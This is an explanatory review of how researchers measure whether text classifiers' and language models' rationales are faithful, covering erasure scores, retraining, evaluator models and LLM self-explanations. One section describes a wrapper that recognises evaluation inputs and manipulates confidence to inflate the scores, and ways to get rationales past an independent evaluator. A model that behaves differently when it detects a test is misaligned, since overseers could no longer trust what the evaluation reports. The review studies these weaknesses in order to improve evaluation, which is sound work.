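Namazov and colleagues used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to evaluate rationales for a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The rationales had strong faithfulness scores, but the model's apparent reasons differed substantially from those of legal experts. The scores were strong partly because one extraction method searches for words that are sufficient and comprehensive, and the other picks the words whose masking changes the prediction most. The expert comparison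 covered only ten cases, but the disagreement may mean that the classifier relies on the wrong things, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to use it.

### Medical coding in 2025

Hospitals assign standard ICD codes to the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's record. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested three models that assign these codes automatically and use attention weights to show their evidence. CAML is a convolutional network, which reads short stretches of text at a time. LAAT is a recurrent network, and PLM-ICD builds on a language model pretrained on medical text.

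Li and colleagues gave each model the full discharge summary, then only the 200 tokens with the most attention (about 13–17% of the text), then everything except those tokens. They measured precision instead of confidence. Precision here is the percentage of a model's eight most probable codes that were correct. The table shows the results on a test set of 19,931 summaries and the two falls in precision calculated from those results.

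| Model | Full text | Top 200 tokens only | Fall (sufficiency) | Top 200 tokens removed | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 17.7 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 | 18.7 | 50.3 |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 6.7 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

CAML's rationales do badly on both scores. The model even assigned codes more accurately from the leftover text than from the rationale.

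Of the other two models, PLM-ICD has slightly better sufficiency, but LAAT has better comprehensiveness, losing far more precision when its top tokens are removed. Li and colleagues attribute PLM-ICD's smaller loss to its pretraining, which they think helps it extract relevant information from the remaining text. Discharge summaries often contain evidence for a code in more than one place, so some can remain after the top tokens are removed. In 150 summaries, Li and colleagues' medical annotators marked about 36 passages for 15 codes, or more than two per code. One patient's long-term use of anti-clotting drugs, for example, was evident from mentions of aspirin and clopidogrel in several places.

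PLM-ICD's lower comprehensiveness doesn't show that its attention weights are less faithful than LAAT's. The score depends on both the quality of the rationale and the model's ability to predict without it, and these tables don't include random deletions, which would help separate the two.

The rationales from CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD overlapped little with the passages annotators marked, with token F1 between 3% and 5%, partly because the marked passages were short, averaging about five tokens. Passages picked by Gemini 2 Flash, a language model from Google, reached 30%. But Gemini selected text that supported a given code, and had no part in the three models' predictions. Its passages may help a hospital check whether a code is right, but they are not evidence of why the three models assigned it.

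## Can the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores be trusted?

Both scores depend on how a classifier reacts to texts that nobody would write. Deleting "brilliant" and "moving" from "a brilliant and moving portrait of grief" leaves "a and portrait of grief", which is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model trained on. If confidence in "positive" then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence, or the model may just handle broken text badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this objection to erasure tests of image classifiers, and it is also the main objection to sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

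Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. For any one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall in confidence, since nothing else changed. But people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a version of BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a researcher tests each word by replacing it with a placeholder. The model's input is then only the placeholder, which never occurred in its sentiment training, so its response and every resulting score depend largely on its random starting weights and training settings.

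Hase and colleagues tested how much it matters how words are removed. They removed random words in five ways, including deleting them, replacing them with placeholders and setting their vectors to zero. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed vectors than with placeholders, although both methods remove the same information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods is also highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features.

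### A model that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a developer could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell whether a text is an original, a rationale or a complement, and, for the last two, which label the model had predicted for the original. With two labels, that makes five cases. They then wrapped the detector around an ordinary classifier:

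- If the text is an original, the classifier handles it as usual.
- If it is a rationale for "positive", the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 1.
- If it is the complement of such a rationale, the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 0.

In their example, a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 0.4 confident when the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 without changing the prediction or the rationale.

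The table shows results on ERASER's film reviews, where each rationale was the top-scoring 10% of the words. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text. The table uses the usual convention for sufficiency, in which lower is better, whereas Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
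|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The F1 score on the original reviews was 92.4 in every case. With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words did better than every unmodified method on both scores, although random highlights do not depend on the model.

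Sufficiency improved less than comprehensiveness because it had less room to improve. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the rationale, but it was still 77.7% confident when the rationale was missing. The detector was also only 85% to 94% accurate on these reviews. On BoolQ, where the detector was usually more accurate, the wrapped model with LIME reached the theoretical limit of 1 for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The limit is 1 because, if a model's confidence on the original text is c, comprehensiveness cannot exceed c and sufficiency cannot fall below c − 1.

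A wrapper like this is contrived, like car software that recognises an emissions test, but it shows that both scores can change enormously without any change in how the model handles real reviews.

### Retraining the model

One proposed fix is to train the model on inputs with missing words. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduces a version of this called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers rank the features of every training and test example with an attribution method, remove the top-ranked share, and train a new model on what is left. They repeat this five times for each method and share because results vary between runs. If the new model is less accurate, the removed features held information that it could not get from the rest.

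ROAR therefore doesn't test the original model. If that model relied on "brilliant" but the retrained model can do equally well with "moving", accuracy will not fall, even though "brilliant" was the right rationale. The ROAR paper acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Metzner and colleagues saw a similar effect with pathology reports, where training without the highlighted words barely reduced accuracy.

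ROAR's retrained model can also learn from which features were removed. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if a selector's choice of features signals the label, the retrained model can learn that signal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that, for images, ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, and that ROAD, a variant that needs less compute and avoids retraining, has the same bias.

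Hase and colleagues instead change how the original model is trained. For each training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words. It also reduced the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER.

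Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs can heavily influence the ordinary scores. The drop may also occur because a model trained on text with missing words has learned to use more of the text, so losing any part of it really does matter less.

Masked training does test the model that makes the predictions, as long as the developer deploys the version trained this way. Like FRESH, it cannot test a classifier that is already in use, and it would not stop anyone from adding a wrapper afterwards.

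### An independent evaluator

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which gives the rationale to a separate evaluator model. The evaluator learns to predict labels from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of hidden features is unrelated to the label, so the evaluator cannot learn a selector's code for conveying the label through its choice of features.

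Their clearest example uses images of handwritten digits. A select-then-predict model called L2X passed its predictor a single pixel from each image, and the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. Given the same pixels, the evaluator identified 11.4%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. For REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid such codes, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

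EVAL-X tests whether the selected features are evidence for the label. It doesn't test the original model either, and a rationale can be good evidence without being what the model used. Hsia and colleagues exploited this gap in two ways. They counted a rationale as undetected if the evaluator's accuracy was within 10% of the model's own.

The first method takes the model's predicted label and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy with ten words per film review and 92.4% with 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the model. The method uses nothing from the model except its prediction. EVAL-X's high scores do have some justification, since these words probably are evidence of what the reviewer thought.

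The second method, which is harder to excuse, tries single words on the evaluator until one produces the desired label. Anyone with access to the evaluator can do this, and others can train their own copies, because the training recipe is simple and uses the original model's data. With four copies voting, rationales of 50 words or more went undetected.

### Softer erasure and rescaled scores

Other fixes keep the original model and change how researchers damage the text or calculate the score. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some elements of each word's vector to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, a word with an attribution score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its elements and a word with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. For soft sufficiency, the words keep about 80% and 10% instead. The soft scores therefore reflect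 every word's weight, whereas the ordinary scores are the same for two methods that pick the same words but weight them differently.

The evidence for the soft scores is thin. Zhao and Aletras counted how often each score rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text:

| Score | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

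Random guessing would get 50%, so 52.9% is weak support even though ties may explain some of the low figures. These versions set negative changes to zero, and a tie counts as a failure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which studies models that generate text, argues that the soft scores may also treat methods unfairly. A method that gives many words high scores destroys more of the text than one that singles out two words, so the paper adjusts for the expected loss of information.

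The scores can also be normalised. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) scales them by the effect of removing all the information, much as Namazov and colleagues did later. It also found that the scores of human rationales could keep fluctuating during training after the model's accuracy had settled, so they depend partly on when training stops. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by that of a random baseline, so anything above 1 is better than random.

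*Normalized AOPC* (2024) examines scores averaged over several rationale lengths, like those in ERASER. It shows that the highest and lowest averages a model can get depend on the model's inner workings, which makes comparisons between models misleading. The paper corrects for this by rescaling the averages, which requires a lot of computation.

All these normalised scores still test the original model, but they still depend on how it responds to text with parts removed. For example, rescaling against a blank text would not expose Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, whose confidence drops to zero whenever it detects that the rationale is missing.

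### Do the measures agree with one another?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared six faithfulness measures in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* and found that they often conflict. In one example, they compared four attribution methods on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked best and word omission, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it, ranked worst when the measure was the share of words that must be removed before the label changes. The two methods swapped places when the measure was sufficiency.

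To decide which measures deserve more trust, Chan and colleagues paired real attributions with random ones and counted how often each measure gave the real one the better score. Zhao and Aletras later used the same kind of test. The table gives the averages for BERT on three datasets and the number of times the model has to run per text.

| Measure | Prefers the real attribution | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
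| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does confidence rise as more important words are added? | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 87 |
| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and took little compute. The last measure did so badly because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs were tied. The figures for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are far higher than those of Zhao and Aletras, who used other attribution methods and the normalised scores.

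The test assumes that a real attribution is more faithful than a random one, which is likely but not certain in each case. It may also favour erasure measures, since LIME and word omission work by removing words. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) adapts the test to written explanations and uses edited models to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it classes her as a singer, a good measure should score an explanation that mentions singing higher than one that cites her album sales.

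More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues' finding that several popular measures correlate weakly, and that the method one measure ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports a similar problem with ROAR, whose ranking of attribution methods depends on whether researchers remove the most or the least relevant features first.

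Some disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is harmless, since they test different claims about a rationale. Disagreement between two versions of the same score is more worrying. In Zhao and Aletras's results, the attribution method DeepLift beat random scores more often than any other method under soft comprehensiveness, but ranked fourth of five under the ordinary version.

### When a rationale merely encodes the label

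Hsia and colleagues' attacks on EVAL-X raise the question of what exactly such a test should detect. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal answer. Let x_v be the words at a set of positions v, and let E_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A rationale encodes the label y if, for some selections that actually occur,

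p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v)

In other words, knowing that the selector chose these words reveals something about the label that the words themselves do not.

One of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. Suppose the selector shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a can infer that c = 1 and raise the probability to 0.9. The rationale therefore encodes the label, and it omits c, which determined the selector's choice.

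ROAR gives this rationale a perfect score because the inputs left after removing it carry no information about the label. A classifier trained on the rationale alone, as in FRESH, would be right 90% of the time, as often as one trained on all three inputs.

EVAL-X does better, but not well enough. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, so higher is better:

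| What the selector shows | Does it encode the label? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b matters | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always goes to a rationale that doesn't encode. But if the rationale may contain only one input, as in the last three rows, the encoding rationale scores best. Length limits are normal in practice because people want short rationales.

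Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v)

The last term is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, given the words shown. It is zero if and only if the rationale doesn't encode. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used, the encoding rationale in the table drops to about −2.5 and the others keep their scores. They prove that a large enough α puts any encoding rationale below any non-encoding one. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but researchers have to estimate them with trained models. When α is large, a small estimation error can greatly lower the score of a non-encoding rationale.

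They also applied STRIPE-X to words picked by the language model Llama 3. Each review described a day and a film with one adjective each, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two adjectives. The prompt asked Llama 3 for every word it used, but in more than 70% of cases it selected the adjective that applied to the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

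A rationale can be unfaithful even if it doesn't encode. A selector that always shows the first three words of a review encodes nothing, but those words may not influence the model. Also, if y in the definition is the label in the data, the test concerns what predicts that label. To learn about a particular model, researchers have to use that model's own outputs as y.

### If nobody optimises for the score

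Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A defender of sufficiency and comprehensiveness can accept this and reply that most researchers haven't built a wrapper. On ordinary models, the scores carry some information. Chan and colleagues found that real attributions scored better than random ones about three times in four. In Hsia and colleagues' experiment, all three attribution methods had higher comprehensiveness than random words on the unmodified classifier.

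Hsia and colleagues answer that benchmarks are meant to be optimised. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, a large image collection, produced real advances in computer vision, but Hsia and colleagues see no sign that raising sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores would do the same for explanations. This is a good argument against using the scores for leaderboards, but it doesn't rule out using them as a diagnostic.

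The reply also depends on nobody optimising the scores, and some researchers already do. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the words with the best scores. Even trying random selections and keeping the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, this random search gave a sufficiency of −0.02 for standard models but 0.15 for those trained on masked texts. They explain that selections that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar to it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the equivalent scores for images.

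Hase and colleagues consider such searches acceptable if the model was trained on masked texts. For other models, the safest use of the scores is to compare a few existing attribution methods on one classifier. A researcher choosing among five methods has little opportunity to exploit a model's quirks, while a company that controls the model and must show a regulator a high score has far more opportunity and a reason to do so.

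## Do language models point to the words they relied on when asked?

A user can get a highlight from a large language model by asking which words mattered. Researchers have adapted the older erasure tests to test these highlights. They ask the model for its answer and for the important words, remove those words, and ask for the answer again.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran this test in three separate conversations. In one example, they gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film "awful" and the "worst" in a long time, and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent.

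1. In the first conversation, the model classifies the review as negative.
2. In the second, it gets the review again and has to list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". It lists "awful" and "worst".
3. In the third, the researchers replace both words with redaction marks and ask for the sentiment again. The model can answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown".

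The model still answered "negative", so its highlight failed. The last step needs a new conversation because the earlier request may by itself lead the model to give the expected answer.

The failure refutes the claim that nobody could determine the sentiment without these two words. It doesn't show that the words had no influence, since the complaints about the accent and the setting may be enough to reveal the sentiment on their own. A pass can also mislead. In another example, the model had to judge whether a news item implies that Microsoft's Hotmail raised its storage to 250MB. It passed because it answered "unknown" once the words it had listed were removed, but those words included the names of three rival companies, which hardly matter to the question.

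The highlight also depended on the form of the request. When Llama 2 had to redact the Ned Kelly review instead of listing words, it blanked out Kelly's surname, "America" and "Irish", but left "awful" and "worst" in place. It made little difference whether the prompt asked about the sentiment in general, what "you" would need to determine it, or what "a human" would need. The model may judge reviews as people do, or it may have been answering a question about the text rather than about itself.

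Madsen and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 on four tasks. The highlights' pass rate depended heavily on the model and the task. Llama 2 70B's highlights were faithful on simple location puzzles and on entailment, but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. The results cover only texts that the model classified correctly, so they leave out the explanations a developer would most want to check, those of the model's mistakes.

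### Scores from a model that rounds

Madsen and colleagues used a yes-or-no check partly because of an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), which applied ERASER's scores to ChatGPT. Huang's team had no access to the model's probabilities, so they asked it to give its confidence as a number, along with an importance score for every word. They compared its word scores on 100 film-review sentences with those from LIME and from word omission, which they call occlusion.

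No method was clearly better. When ChatGPT answered first and explained afterwards, its own scores and LIME's both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, and sufficiency was 0.22 for its own scores and 0.20 for LIME's. When it explained first, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for its own scores and 0.17 for LIME's, and sufficiency was 0.25 and 0.22, respectively. Yet the methods differed greatly in which words they marked as important.

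This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's highlights were as good as LIME's, because the measurements were coarse. ChatGPT mostly wrote round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9. Deleting a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words when it answered first, and for 82.6% when it explained first. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but only 5.69 different importance scores when it answered first and 2.72 when it explained first. When Huang and colleagues supplied examples with finer scores, ChatGPT tended to copy the score given for a particular word, so its scores may imitate what a person would write rather than measure anything in the model.

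### Self-explanations against attribution

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared the words that models named with words chosen by attribution methods. They masked each set of words and counted how often the predicted label changed. For each text, both sets had as many words as the human highlight.

At first the test barely worked. On e-SNLI, masking the whole text changed none of the answers from Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time whatever the text, so no choice of words could have scored well on the test. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models further on each task's labels and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of labels that masking changed after this training. In MedicalBios, the model identifies a person's medical occupation from a short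 biography. Gradient × input is an attribution method that multiplies each word's gradient by its vector.

| Dataset and model | Words the model named | Gradient × input | Random words | Human highlights | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B | 33.0 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
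| FEVER, Mistral 7B | 7.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| FEVER, Llama 3 8B | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 18.0 | 29.7 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral 7B | 8.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 85.0 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 72.6 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 8B | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 | 73.2 |

The words chosen by gradient × input, an attribution method, scored better than the words the models named in all nine rows of the results table. On e-SNLI, the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named scored worse than random ones. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution is more faithful than asking the model.

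But the training may have exaggerated the difference. It taught the models to output labels, and may have made them worse at listing words when asked. After training, the overlap between Llama 3's words and the human highlights on e-SNLI fell from 43 to 30. A model that lists too few words, or words that aren't in the text, also gets fewer words masked, which may explain how it can do worse than chance. On MedicalBios, where the models were already 83% to 90% accurate without extra training, attribution did better for Mistral and Llama 2. But for Llama 3, masking the words the model listed changed 36.9% of labels, compared with 28.8% for the best attribution method.

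Human highlights changed the label more often than gradient × input did in eight of the nine rows, although the annotators knew nothing about these models. So the test partly measures how much evidence the words contain, whether or not the model would have used them.

### Has the picture changed?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have improved the tests more than they have updated the models they test. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, to name the one word that mattered most in a short message. Redacting that word changed the predicted sentiment in 12.4% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version and 13.4% for the 13-billion version. They also redacted each word in turn to find the one whose redaction lowered the model's confidence most. Redacting this word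 changed the prediction in 34.2% of cases for the smaller version and 30.4% for the larger.

This second method chooses words by nearly the same operation as the test, so its result is close to the best that any single word could achieve. The fair comparison for the models' 12.4% is therefore 34.2%, not 100%. The models still found a decisive word less than half as often as the second method did.

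Larger models do better on a related test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer would change, then gave them the edited text to classify. On ERASER's film reviews, edits made with the basic prompt changed the model's answer in 3% of cases for the smallest Llama model and 82% for the largest, and in 17% and 94% for the smallest and largest Qwen models.

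A model that writes well can turn any review positive without knowing which words drove its first answer, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Llama 2 passed Madsen and colleagues' version of this test by rewriting nearly all of the Ned Kelly review. The largest Qwen model made smaller edits, but their edit distance still averaged 22% of the review's length, and only 54% of the changes fell on words that people had marked as evidence.

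Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a version closer to a highlight test, in which the model first listed the words behind its answer and could then change only those. They report that this made the edits match human highlights better but lowered faithfulness. Their detailed results are more mixed, with the success rate rising in 11 of 20 cases and falling in nine compared with the basic prompt. It fell in all six cases for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, so the words these models listed were a worse guide to what would change their answer than an unrestricted edit. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that such edits can be highly faithful but need checking one at a time.

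These Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable. Because larger models passed more often, the 2026 models probably would too, but these experiments don't show whether they would also be better at naming the words they used.

Attribution methods have also had to adapt, because companies don't reveal the gradients of their closed models and answers are often longer than one label. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the response. They consider it circular to ask the model itself, since the explanation comes from the same process that needs checking. But their method learns which prompt and response sentences tend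 to go together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

### Which objections can researchers meet?

Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiments to support their objections to deletion tests, but the earlier results help show how serious each objection is.

**Answers vary between runs.** Huang and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues turned off random sampling, and Madsen and colleagues used one run with little randomness. This makes an experiment easier to repeat but tests only one of the answers a user might get. Suppose instead that a model is run 100 times on each version of a review. It answers "negative" 95 times on the original, 55 times without the words it named, and 90 times without the same number of random words. Removing the named words lowers the frequency of "negative" by 0.40, compared with 0.05 for the random words. These frequencies provide the graded confidence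 that Huang and colleagues couldn't get from ChatGPT's round numbers. The explanation may vary between runs too, so each version of it needs its own test.

Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so researchers need control edits, such as removing random words or changing punctuation. When Fayyaz and colleagues removed random words from e-SNLI texts, 28.3% of Llama 3's labels changed, compared with 22.3% when they removed the words the model had picked, so the 22.3% is no evidence that it chose well. On MedicalBios, removing random words changed only 0.9% of labels, which makes the 16.1% for the model's picks convincing evidence. To judge a single text, researchers would need several control edits to that text.

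Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. ChatGPT's accuracy was 92% when it only classified, 88% when it explained afterwards, and 85% when it explained first. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt the same when they calculated the LIME and occlusion scores.

**An edited text may trigger a refusal.** ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words until Huang and colleagues told it to do its best even if the sentence made no sense. Madsen and colleagues' "unknown" option turns a refusal into a usable answer, but a model may choose "unknown" just because it sees redaction marks. The same problem arises in Dhaini and colleagues' variant, which redacts the five most important words of a written explanation and lets the model answer "insufficient". Redacting random words would detect a model that reacts to the marks themselves. It would not detect one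 that recognises its own highlights, much as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper recognised rationales, but there is no need to assume that an ordinary model does this.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that a text edited by the model may contain patterns that the same model favours. Researchers can check this by having a person or another model make the same change in different words.

**A more serious objection is that a model may answer from prior knowledge.** Masking the whole text reveals when the answer doesn't depend on the text at all, but it doesn't help when the model can guess the missing words. ChatGPT was 0.90 confident that "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was positive, and still 0.80 confident when only "One of the, movies" remained. Even without "greatest", "One of the" suggests praise.

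An unchanged answer shows that "greatest" wasn't necessary, but the model may still have relied on the word when it was there, as with the review that calls a film "brilliant" twice. Repeated sampling and control edits can't rule this out. Replacing "greatest" with "dullest" would stop the model from guessing the original word, but it would also add new evidence, so a changed answer might only show that the model responds to "dullest".

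The objection applies less to positive results. If deleting the named words changes the answer but comparable control edits don't, those words affected the answer. Deletion can therefore provide stronger evidence that the model used the highlighted words than that it didn't use them.

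## How do models learn to write rationales, and why is select-then-predict a poor fit?

Select-then-predict models and deletion tests need rationales made of words from the input, but the reason for a label isn't always in the input, as with the hamburger question from CoS-E. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The label is neutral, and the written rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A highlight could mark "mother" and "daughter", but neither sentence states that a woman standing behind a child may not be her mother, which is the reason for the label.

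Highlights also leave out how words relate to each other. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that picks "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" to justify an entailment. A reader can't tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it connected those two words at all.

Rajani and colleagues compared the two kinds of rationale by giving a BERT classifier the human rationale and the answer choices, but not the question. The classifier answered 53.0% of the CoS-E questions correctly from highlighted words and 84.5% from written explanations. Much of this difference may come from explanations that name the answer, as 58% of them do. When the classifier was also given the question, its accuracy was 63.8% without explanations and 89.8% with them. With explanations that shared no words with any answer choice, it was only 67.6%.

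### The orders of explaining and predicting

A system that writes rationales can explain first, predict first, or produce both in one output. A pipeline is a strict form of explain-then-predict in which the predictor receives the rationale but not the input. This makes it the free-text counterpart of a select-then-predict model.

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict | input → rationale, then input + rationale → label |
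| Pipeline | input → rationale, then rationale alone → label |
| Predict-then-explain | input → label, then input + label → rationale |
| Joint output | input → label + rationale, from one model |

Sun describes the same designs with probabilities. If x is the input, y the label and z the rationale, explain-then-predict draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z). Predict-then-explain draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). Joint output draws both from p(y, z | x).

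Even a joint output has to start with either the label or the rationale. If the label comes first,

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

which is predict-then-explain with a single model doing both steps. The label and the rationale may still depend on the same internal computation.

### The first systems

Camburu and colleagues trained recurrent networks on e-SNLI in two of these ways. In their predict-then-explain model, one part of the network turned the two sentences into vectors, a classifier chose the label, and a decoder wrote the explanation with that label as its first word. Training minimised

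α × loss on the label + (1 − α) × loss on the explanation

with α = 0.6. In their pipeline, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a separately trained network predicted the label from the explanation alone.

The predict-then-explain model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, almost as many as a model that gave no explanations (84.01%). But when Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations for the 80 correctly labelled pairs among the first 100, only 34.68% were correct. The pipeline labelled fewer pairs correctly (81.71%), but 64.27% of its explanations were correct.

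They took this as a reason to trust that the pipeline gets labels right for the right reasons. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because they chose the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the pipeline for its explanations. The pipeline also had an attention mechanism, and without it, 49.8% of its explanations were correct. An explanation's correctness is also weak evidence of whether the model used it.

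They also tested whether a model that sees only the hypothesis can write explanations. This model can get about two thirds of the labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations were correct, compared with about 28 for the predict-then-explain model, which saw both sentences. Shortcuts in the data therefore help much more with labels than with explanations, so a wrong explanation can be a warning that the model took a shortcut.

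Rajani and colleagues built an explain-then-predict system called CAGE. They trained GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to generate an explanation from a prompt containing a question, its answer choices and the words "commonsense says". BERT then predicted the answer from the question, the explanation and the answer choices. Adding the explanations raised accuracy on the validation questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. On a later version of the dataset, with five answer choices instead of three, CAGE scored 55.7%, slightly below BERT without explanations, which scored 56.7%. In some of CAGE's errors, the explanation contained the right answer but BERT predicted another.

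BERT did use the explanations in other cases. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. They also trained GPT to explain after seeing the answer, using a prompt that ended with the answer and "because". These explanations were often identical to those from the explain-first version or differed only in word order, so a reader could not reliably tell whether GPT had written an explanation before or after seeing the answer.

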